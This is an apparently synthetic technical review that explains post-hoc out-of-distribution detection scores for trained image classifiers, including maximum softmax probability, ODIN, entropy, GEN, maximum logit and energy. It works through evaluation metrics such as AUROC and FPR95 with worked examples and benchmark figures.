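# Post-hoc out-of-distribution scores for trained classifiers: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour

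## What is a post-hoc out-of-distribution score, and how is it judged?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs mostly match the labels on many examples of each class. The trained network then assigns every picture to a class on the list, even if the picture fits none of them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently classifies a crab as "clapping", although its training set held no crabs. Other mistakes are easier to understand. In the tests in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), networks took donuts for bagels and Galápagos fur seals for sea lions, because the list had no class for donuts or fur seals.

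An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same classes and the same kind of data as the training set. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is none of the training classes. OOD detection tries to catch OOD inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. A post-hoc OOD score is a number computed from an already trained network, and it should be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs. The response to a low score depends on the application. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention calling for human help, switching to a safe state, or making no prediction.

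The problem has several names. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace them all to the failure of the closed-set assumption, which is that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Open-set recognition trains a model on some of the classes in a dataset, then tests whether it can classify those and reject the rest. Novelty detection is the special case of a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, which describes a standard benchmark for the field, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that open-set recognition and OOD detection have essentially the same goal, and that splitting them into two literatures has mostly done harm.

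### From pixels to probabilities

Almost all of a classifier's layers serve to turn the input x into its penultimate features h, the vector of activations that enters the last linear layer. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The result, z = Wh + b, holds one raw number per class, and these numbers are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

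pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is also the one with the largest logit.

Each step is computed from the one before, so later steps can't recover information that an earlier step discards. The largest loss, and the hardest to inspect, happens between the input and h. The training objective depends only on the known classes, so a network trained with a bagel class but no donut class may never learn a feature that separates the two. If two images have the same h, any score computed only from h or later steps will be the same for both.

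The step from features to logits can lose more information. ResNet-50, the convolutional network that most papers in this literature test on, has 2,048 penultimate features and, when trained on ImageNet, 1,000 logits. So h can move in some directions in feature space without changing the logits. These directions form W's null space. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an image is altered heavily while its features change only within the null space. The result looks like no training image yet keeps its confident classification. The common vision transformer ViT-B, by contrast, has only 768 features for the same 1,000 logits, so its last layer need not have a null space, though W may still shrink some directions to almost nothing.

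Finally, softmax removes any shift common to all the logits. Logits of (2, 1) and (12, 11) both give probabilities of about 73% and 27%, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Wang and colleagues describe this as discarding the norm of the logits, which is slightly imprecise, because doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) changes the probabilities.

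### Scores, thresholds and the meaning of "post-hoc"

A score S assigns a single number to each input, and a threshold λ turns that number into a decision. In the convention of Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the detector accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Papers differ on the sign: Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, let high values mean unfamiliar, and a minus sign converts one convention into the other. The units carry no meaning of their own. Any strictly increasing function of a score gives exactly the same decisions once the threshold moves with it, so a score of 0.9 on one method and 14 on another say nothing about which input is more familiar. (How to pick λ for a system in use is a question of its own, which comes up near the end.)

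A post-hoc score is computed from a trained network without retraining it, changing its loss function or adding an output for "none of these". Krumpl and colleagues note that retraining is resource-intensive and that a fixed network keeps the accuracy its owners chose it for. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, every post-hoc method run on ResNet-50 has the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.18%, because the underlying network is the same. Networks from methods that intervene in training range from 72.81% to 76.55%, so retraining does not always lower accuracy, but the retrained network's accuracy has to be checked.

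Krumpl and colleagues also count it as an advantage that post-hoc methods need no prior exposure to OOD data. The formulas themselves need none, but many scores have a setting to tune, and both Krumpl and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tune such settings on a validation set that includes OOD images, though Zhang and colleagues keep the classes in their OOD validation set out of the test. Some post-hoc scores also need the original training data, either to compute averages or to store the features of training images, so someone who downloads only a network's weights cannot use them.

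A post-hoc score cannot improve the classifier's features, so it has to work with whatever separation ordinary training produced. This restriction rules out outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a collection of known outliers, and losses that pull each class into a tighter cluster.

### New classes and changed conditions

In the benchmarks, "out-of-distribution" has a narrower meaning than "unlike the training data". A blurred photograph of a dog is unlike the sharp ones in the training set, but it still shows a dog. A change in how images look that leaves their classes the same is called covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call the blurred dog something new. Three ImageNet variants provide such images for testing. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur, ImageNet-R changes the style,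 and ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition doesn't fit this usage perfectly. It counts a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its mass lies where the training distribution has almost none. Badly corrupted images of dogs might well meet that condition, but in practice the class decides. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply this rule strictly, counting an image as OOD for ImageNet only if no object from any of the 1,000 classes appears anywhere in it, including the background. In borderline cases, they accept the northern elephant seal as OOD because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion, but exclude the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is an ImageNet class name, even though the Latin name given for that class covers only the Bornean species.

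The field further divides OOD test sets into near-OOD, new classes that are hard to tell from the known ones, and far-OOD, new classes that are plainly different. These are the sets that recur:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and each serves as near-OOD data for a classifier trained on the other.
- ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images supply the ID side of most large tests.
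- SSB-hard consists of 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection.
- NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every one by eye.
- iNaturalist, in this literature, usually means 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 species.
- Textures contains 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes.
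- OpenImage-O is a set of 17,632 varied photographs that Wang and colleagues had human annotators select one by one, without starting from a list of tags.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near-OOD group and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far-OOD group. They had grouped the CIFAR test sets by content, with digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. That didn't work with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped those sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore lower than far-OOD scores partly because of how the groups were chosen. Not everyone uses these groups. *MM++* (2026), which proposes a score that draws on several layers, lists ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 as near-OOD and NINCO as far-OOD, so its near-OOD results concern images that Zhang and colleagues would want a detector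 to accept. Several of the sets also contain images that do show a known class, an error that matters when comparing methods.

### Two measures of separation

The usual measure of a score's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs a detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used this interpretation when they set up the standard tests in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

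One can therefore find the AUROC by counting pairs of one ID and one OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 6, 3 and 2. The 9 and the 7 are higher than all three OOD scores, and the 4 is higher than the 3 and the 2. The ID input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 89%. A tie would count as half a pair. A score that carries no information gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

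AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it stays the same if the sign of the score is flipped and the roles of ID and OOD are swapped, so AUROC values are comparable between papers with opposite conventions. AUROC also ignores how common OOD inputs are, which is convenient in a benchmark but less so in a factory where one item in ten thousand is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a precision-recall curve for that reason. An ID image that the classifier gets wrong is still ID, so rejecting it counts against the detector, even if a user would want the warning. Detecting errors and detecting new classes are therefore separate tasks.

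FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at a single threshold λ, chosen so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. The best detector in the main comparison of Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer with a feature-based score, still accepts 84% of the donuts and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals at this threshold.

With three ID inputs, accepting 95% has to mean accepting all three. In the example above the threshold drops to 4, the OOD input with score 6 gets in, and the FPR95 is one in three. Changing a single score shows how the two measures come apart:

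| ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 | Share of ID inputs flagged when the detector must catch 95% of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 2 | 8/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 9, 7, 1 | 6, 3, 2 | 6/9 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 9, 7, 4 | 10, 3, 2 | 6/9 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

An ID input with the very low score of 1 and an OOD input with the very high score of 10 lower the AUROC equally, but they affect the FPR95 differently. Accepting the ID input that scores 1 requires a threshold so low that every input is accepted, whereas the OOD input that scores 10 is one mistake out of three. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, which may be odd or badly lit photographs, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

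The table includes the last column because some papers also call that metric FPR@95. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that the "FPR@95" figures of two benchmarks are different metrics, because the benchmarks use different classes as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD inputs are caught. Swapping the positive class reverses the ranking of the invented scores in the last two rows. FPR figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define the metric the same way.

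AUROC and FPR95 also disagree on real data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show no ImageNet class, including a freshwater fish called a Denison barb whose official label is "electric ray". They ran 21 post-hoc scores on EVA02-L, a strong vision transformer, and reported the best result for each test set. The best AUROC on their images is 84.2%, slightly better than the 83.3% on an older set, IN1k-OOD, but the best FPR95 is 65.0%, much worse than the 48.2% on IN1k-OOD. This comparison mixes methods, because on both sets the score with the best AUROC is not the one with the best FPR95. Across the 15 test sets in their comparison, the best score depends on the measure used in six.

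Small differences in FPR95 may also be sampling noise. FPR95 is measured as an average over the OOD images in the test set, so with the threshold held fixed, its standard error is at most 1/(2√n) for n independently drawn images. For 655 images, Rozumnyi and colleagues put this bound at 1.95 percentage points. A two-point difference between methods on a test set this size is therefore weak evidence, but the gap of almost 17 points between the two test sets is far too large to be sampling noise.

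### A two-class example

A toy network small enough to work through by hand makes the differences between scores easier to see. It has two classes, A and B, and three penultimate features. The logits are simply the first two features, with no bias:

z = Wh, where W has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0)

The third feature does not affect the logits, so the null space of W is the third axis. In the invented training data, class A has the mean feature vector (8, 3, 1) and class B has (3, 8, 1). Within each class, the features vary independently, with variances 1, 1 and 0.25.

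Five inputs arrive:

| Input | Features h | Logits z | How it relates to class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (8, 3, 1) | (8, 3) | Exactly at the mean |
| Ambiguous | (5.5, 5.5, 1) | (5.5, 5.5) | Halfway to the mean of class B |
| Weak | (5, 0, 1) | (5, 0) | The first two features are each lower by 3 |
| Off-axis | (8, 3, 4) | (8, 3) | Only the third feature differs |
| Half-length | (4, 1.5, 0.5) | (4, 1.5) | Every feature is half as large |

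The network assigns the typical, weak, off-axis and half-length inputs to class A, and the ambiguous one is a tie. The off-axis input is already indistinguishable from the typical one at the logits. The example does not specify which of the five inputs are truly OOD. An ambiguous input could belong to a new class or be an unusual member of a known one, and a score computed from the network cannot determine which.

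### What each score reads

Wang and colleagues group existing scores by whether they use the probabilities, the logits or the features. Methods that use more than one of these are harder to categorize. Krumpl and colleagues count methods that alter the features before computing logits as hybrids, alongside ViM, whereas Rozumnyi and colleagues put them in a separate group. In the table, "several of these" covers both these methods and hybrids such as ViM.

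| What the score reads | Main scores | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Maximum softmax probability (MSP); ODIN | The probability of the predicted class; ODIN first rescales the logits and slightly alters the input |
| Logits | Maximum logit; energy | The largest logit; the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits |
| Features | Mahalanobis distance; deep nearest neighbours | Closeness to a class mean, relative to the spread of the training data; closeness to individual training examples |
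| Several of these | ViM; activation shaping (ReAct, ASH, SCALE) | The energy score combined with the part of h that training features rarely use; a score, usually energy, computed after clipping, pruning or rescaling h |

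## What does softmax confidence reveal about unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest post-hoc score is a number that the classifier already computes, the probability of its own answer. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

MSP needs no training data, no tuning and no computation beyond running the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline, and later papers still report it alongside their own methods.

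To find out what MSP depends on, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the largest logit. If ŷ is the predicted class, the result is

S(x) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(z_ŷ − zⱼ)))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Only the gaps between the top logit and the others appear in it. A gap of 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and a gap of 5 adds only 0.007, so the smallest gaps make up nearly all of it. When there are few classes, MSP is close to a measure of the winner's lead over the runner-up.

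### Misleading probabilities, useful rankings

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, handwritten digits (MNIST) and several kinds of text, then mixed the test data with data from elsewhere. These are some of their results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Mean MSP on the unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes from the SUN dataset | 72% | 95% |
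| CIFAR-100 | Scenes from the SUN dataset | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST (letters in printed typefaces) | 92% | 85% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier gave its predicted class an average probability of 91% on random noise. This is not the probability that the prediction is correct, since the noise contains no digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. A network therefore seldom spreads probability evenly over the classes, even for an input that resembles none of them.

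But the same score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be 100% if every digit scored 99% and every noise image 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports a similarly high mean MSP of 99.1% on MNIST test images, for a different digit classifier. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards one on the training images, which widens the gap between the largest logit and the others, and new images of the same kind mostly have a wide gap too. Noise has a smaller gap, which the softmax still turns into a large probability. The threshold therefore has to be chosen from the scores of real ID inputs, since a seemingly cautious 90% would accept much of the noise.

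The weakest result in the table, 61%, comes from a network that labels each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored single words, and they note that the weblog sentences are unusually close to the training data. Blogs use the same parts of speech, so the change is mostly in style and vocabulary, which would count as covariate shift in image benchmarks. A detector of new classes arguably should accept most of those words. Their topic classifiers give a cleaner test of new classes in text. With five of 20 newsgroups withheld from training, MSP detected posts from those groups with an AUROC of 75%, and with 12 of 52 news subjects withheld, it reached 95%.

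### Doubt between known classes

With only two classes, MSP depends on a single gap, so it is easy to compute for the five inputs of the two-class example:

| Input | Logits | Lead of the top logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (8, 3) | 5 | 0.993 |
| Weak | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.993 |
| Off-axis | (8, 3) | 5 | 0.993 |
| Half-length | (4, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Ambiguous | (5.5, 5.5) | 0 | 0.500 |

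A detector with a threshold of 0.95 accepts the first three inputs and flags the other two. The weak input's first two features are each three standard deviations below the class A mean, and the off-axis input's third feature is six standard deviations above the class A mean. Both still get the same score as the typical input. The ambiguous input gets the lowest possible score, whether or not it belongs to a known class.

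MSP therefore measures how strongly a network favours one known class over the others, not whether the input is novel. Inputs from a new class often get a lower MSP because they tend to match no known class well, which makes the gaps between logits smaller. But an input can get a high MSP if its class resembles one known class much more than the rest. For example, a network with a bagel class and 999 others can give a donut a high MSP because it looks more like a bagel than like any of the alternatives, even if it is a poor match for a bagel.

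The opposite mistake, a low score for a difficult image of a known class, is also common. Krumpl and colleagues examined it by splitting the ID images into correctly classified and misclassified ones. Averaged over their 56 ResNet-50 models and four groups of OOD data, MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%. For misclassified ID images, the AUROC was 67.70%, so an OOD image outranked a misclassified ID image in almost a third of pairs. Among ID images alone, MSP separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 84.75%, which suggests that much of what it detects is the likelihood of a classification error.

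Krumpl and colleagues give the same breakdown for KNN and GRAM, two scores that do not use the probabilities. KNN is the deep nearest-neighbour score, and GRAM compares statistics from many of the network's layers with those of the training data.

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct ID against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
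| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP is the best of the three on images that the classifier gets right. A network's overall AUROC is the average of its first two columns, weighted by its accuracy. For a network that is right 76% of the time, MSP's two figures combine to about 85%, whereas Krumpl and colleagues report 87.93% overall for KNN. MSP falls behind only because of the images that the classifier gets wrong, so its results also depend on which images count as ID. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID side in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all test images. The difference is minor for their CIFAR-10 network, which has a 5% error rate, but could matter for CIFAR-100, where the error rate is 21%.

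MSP's low scores for hard ID images help an operator who wants warnings of likely errors. GRAM cannot provide those warnings, since its 50.03% is chance level. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores computed from the probabilities were best at finding misclassified images on both kinds of network, while other families of scores were best at detecting OOD images. They also cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. MSP's low scores for hard ID images are more of a problem for an operator who wants to collect and label new classes, because the collection will fill with difficult examples of the old ones.

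### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a large family of networks becomes confident on inputs sufficiently unlike the training data. Many convolutional networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As long as the same units stay positive, each layer only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to a single formula of the same type, z = Vx + a. V and a change when a unit switches on or off. These switches divide the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

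The proof follows an input x as a factor α scales it up, so that αx moves outwards along a straight ray:

1. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region for good.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. As a function of α this is a straight line with slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩.
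3. The class with the steepest line eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead over each of them then grows without limit.
4. Every exponential in the denominator of MSP shrinks to zero, so MSP tends to 1.

Suppose two classes have logits 2α and 1.9α + 5. Increasing α beyond 50 raises MSP toward 1 without making the input look any more like the first class. At α = 50 the logits are equal and MSP is 0.5. At α = 100 the first class leads by 5 and MSP is 0.993. At α = 200 it leads by 15 and MSP is within one part in a million of 1.

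The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear in the sense just described, which allows leaky ReLU, max or average pooling and residual connections. It also requires that no region's V have two identical rows, because the logits of those two classes would then differ by a constant however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network. Even when both conditions hold, the result applies to almost every direction but not all, because two classes can tie for the steepest slope in exceptional ones. The theorem does not cover vision transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear. Strictly speaking, it also does not cover Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, which used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

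The condition that matters most in practice is that inputs can grow without limit, whereas pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of uniform random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence on each one. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence on each network. Noise images with very high confidence therefore exist within the valid pixel range too, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

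Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques operating on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. That goes slightly beyond what they proved, because a detector that also flagged abnormally large logits could catch some of them. The conclusion is right for MSP, because inputs far from the training data score close to its maximum. The cause is the ReLU architecture. In radial basis function networks, which they use as a contrast, the outputs are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, the bumps vanish, the logits approach zero, and the probabilities approach 1/K for K classes. Extra training does not remove the problem from ReLU networks. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, scaling the input still raised its confidence to 99.9%, at a median factor of 45.3.

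The theorem shows that high softmax confidence does not guarantee that the training data contained similar examples. It does not explain ordinary benchmark failures, where the OOD inputs are normal photographs rather than very distant points on a ray.

Large logit gaps also cause a numerical problem. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. This flattening near 1 is called softmax saturation. In exact arithmetic, a larger gap still gives a higher MSP, but in the common 32-bit number format, the MSP rounds to exactly 1 for every gap above about 17, so all those inputs get the same score.

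### ODIN: a higher temperature and a small push

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, the first well-known attempt to improve detection using the same softmax probabilities. ODIN changes how strongly the softmax responds to gaps between the logits, then alters the input image.

The first change is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

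pₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. People more often use temperature scaling for calibration, which means adjusting the probabilities so that answers given with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Salehi and colleagues point out that calibration needs a much lower T than ODIN, which uses T = 1,000 in its main illustration. At that temperature every probability is close to 1/K and useless as a probability, but the tiny remaining differences can still be used to rank the inputs.

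With two classes the order cannot change, because MSP depends on one gap and dividing it by T keeps larger gaps larger. It takes a third class for temperature to matter. Here are two invented inputs:

| Logits | Gaps to the top logit | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 0) | 2 and 10 | 0.881 | 0.3347 |
| (10, 7, 7) | 3 and 3 | 0.909 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1 the second input scores higher, because its runner-up is further behind. At T = 1,000 the first input scores higher, because its average gap is 6 against 3. An approximation for large T explains the switch:

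S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σⱼ (z_ŷ − zⱼ))

The gaps now enter as a plain sum, so the distant classes count as much as the runner-up. Liang and colleagues argue that this favours ID images. Their example is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, whose "dog" logit is close to "cat" but far above "truck", as in the first row of the table. They contrast it with an image from outside the training classes, which also has one large logit but whose other logits are close together. The next term of the approximation subtracts the mean squared gap divided by 2T. This lowers the scores of ID images more, because their squared gaps tend to be larger, but a high T makes the term negligible. In their experiments, the benefit of raising T levelled off above roughly T = 100.

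Raising the softmax temperature does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that if the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, so does that gap divided by a temperature of 1,000, and the confidence still tends to 1.

The second change is a small perturbation of the image. ODIN first runs the image through the network and finds the top class. It then computes the gradient of the log of that class's probability with respect to the pixels, in other words how much each pixel value affects the score. Next it shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

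x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Finally, ODIN runs the altered image through the network and takes the top probability at temperature T as the score. In the setting with T = 1,000, the size of the change, ε, was 0.0012. ODIN reverses a known attack, in which equally small changes lower the probability of the true class until the network misclassifies the image. It doesn't need to know the true class, because it raises the probability of whichever class the network already predicts. The class label still comes from the original image.

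The perturbation helps detection only if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. For small ε, the log of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. On the networks that Liang and colleagues examined, this sum tended to be larger for ID images than for most sets of OOD images, even among images with the same starting score, so the perturbation tends to raise ID scores more. This is an observation about particular networks and datasets, and no theorem guarantees that an unfamiliar image has a small gradient. Too large an ε makes detection worse because the small-ε approximation breaks down.

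Temperature scaling and input perturbation may also help each other. At T = 1, an image whose top probability is near 1 has almost no gradient, so the perturbation can hardly raise that probability. At T = 1,000, no image has a top probability near 1, and the gradient reflects how strongly the pixels affect the gap between the top logit and the average of the others. Liang and colleagues found that the combination worked better overall than either change alone. The perturbation requires an extra backward and forward pass for every image.

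### The tuning data and the later re-test

In the original experiments, ODIN lowered the FPR95 for every pair of datasets in the main comparison. With a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as OOD data, it reduced the FPR95 from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3% and raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. In the same test on a Wide ResNet, the FPR95 fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

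The gain nearly disappeared when Liang and colleagues took the new classes from the same dataset as the old ones, training on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and testing on the other 20. On DenseNet, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and the AUROC rose from 76.6% to 77.8%. Neither score did well on this test, which is the closest of theirs to what later benchmarks call near-OOD.

The way the settings were chosen also gives ODIN an advantage over MSP, which has nothing to tune. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on them, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images of that dataset. In a real application, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Liang and colleagues say, citing an appendix, that the choice of OOD images for tuning appears unimportant. *Generalized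 ODIN* (2020) nevertheless objected that the procedure produces a separate ε for each OOD dataset, and proposed a search for ε that needs no OOD data.

Zhang and colleagues later re-tested ODIN on classes that had not been used to tune it. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data, ODIN had an AUROC of 82.87% and MSP had 88.03%. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 1.85 and 0.25 points, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the five-point gap. ODIN with T = 1 and ε = 0 is MSP, so the tuned settings made detection worse on these test images. A mild calibration temperature with no perturbation gave 88.09%, almost the same as MSP.

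The reversal can't be attributed to tuning alone, because Zhang and colleagues also used a different network and different test images. They excluded two of ODIN's original test sets, the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scene collection LSUN, because visible artefacts in those images make detection trivial. ODIN performed worse than MSP on near-OOD data in all four of their benchmarks but better on far-OOD data in three. Its original advantage seems to have been real for images plainly different from the training data, but to have been little guide to its performance on similar ones.

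### Entropy and GEN

MSP uses only the largest probability directly, while other scores use all of them. The entropy −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally, so its negative can serve as a familiarity score. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a close equivalent, the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, and its results closely followed those of MSP. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) likewise found no significant advantage for entropy on ordinary overconfident networks. It did find an advantage after training with a special loss that keeps the probabilities more even, but needing special training means the method is no longer purely post-hoc.

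*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes another training loss, reports similar results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, entropy had an AUROC of 86.24% and MSP 86.06%. With SVHN, the figures were 88.40% and 88.16%, but the standard deviation between training runs was more than three points for both scores, so the random seed mattered far more than the choice of score. In some runs, the network confidently assigned house numbers to CIFAR-10 classes such as animals and vehicles.

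*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) proposes a generalised entropy score that works with any trained softmax classifier. The score sums pₖ^γ(1 − pₖ)^γ over the most probable classes, with γ between 0 and 1, and a lower total marks an input as more familiar. A small γ makes the score sensitive to small probabilities. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of only 0.001 adds about 0.5 to the total, so many such classes can make an input score as much less familiar even when its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is close to 1.

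With two classes, entropy and GEN depend only on the gap between the two logits, as MSP does, and rank the five example inputs in the same order. With more classes the rankings can differ, but no function of the probabilities can separate the typical input from the weak one. Their logits, (8, 3) and (5, 0), differ by 3 in both classes, so softmax gives them the same probabilities.

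## What is gained by scoring the raw logits?

A score computed from the raw logits can tell the typical and weak inputs apart. The maximum logit and the energy score both do this, and like MSP they need only one run of the network and no training data.

### The maximum logit

The maximum logit score is the network's largest raw output:

S(x) = maxₖ zₖ

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, but ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds. Suppose a network assigns a logit of 12 to each of five similar breeds when shown a clear photograph of a dog. Although the network was trained on thousands of such dogs, MSP is only about 0.2 because the softmax divides the probability among the five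 breeds, while the maximum logit is still 12.

Their results fit this argument fairly well:

| Training data | Mean AUROC of MSP | Mean AUROC of maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.08% | 90.22% |
| ImageNet | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 76.0% | 85.8% |

More than half of the gain on Places365 comes from one test set of computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On Places69, which contains scenes from classes outside the 365 and is the hardest of the five sets, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

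Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a score that uses only the probabilities. For each class, they averaged the probabilities of the validation images that the network assigned to that class. The score measures how closely a new image's probabilities match the nearest of these averages. If the network usually splits its probability among five breeds, an image with that split counts as normal. This score averaged 88.7% on ImageNet and 85.8% on Places365, at least as good as the maximum logit, but they preferred the maximum logit because it needs no validation images. The result suggests that MSP struggles with similar classes largely because it uses only one probability, and not only because the softmax removes information.

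The maximum logit also works for networks that have no softmax. A multi-label network gives each class its own yes-or-no output, because one picture can show both a dog and a car. On such a network trained on the MS-COCO photographs, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying a softmax to the logits to compute MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also found a gain in street scenes, where the network classifies every pixel. MSP drops along the border between two objects, which causes false alarms, while the maximum logit can stay level as the prediction changes from one class to the other. On real driving scenes with motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown objects, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 92.6%, against 87.7% for MSP.

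### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that draws on all the logits:

S(x; T) = T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

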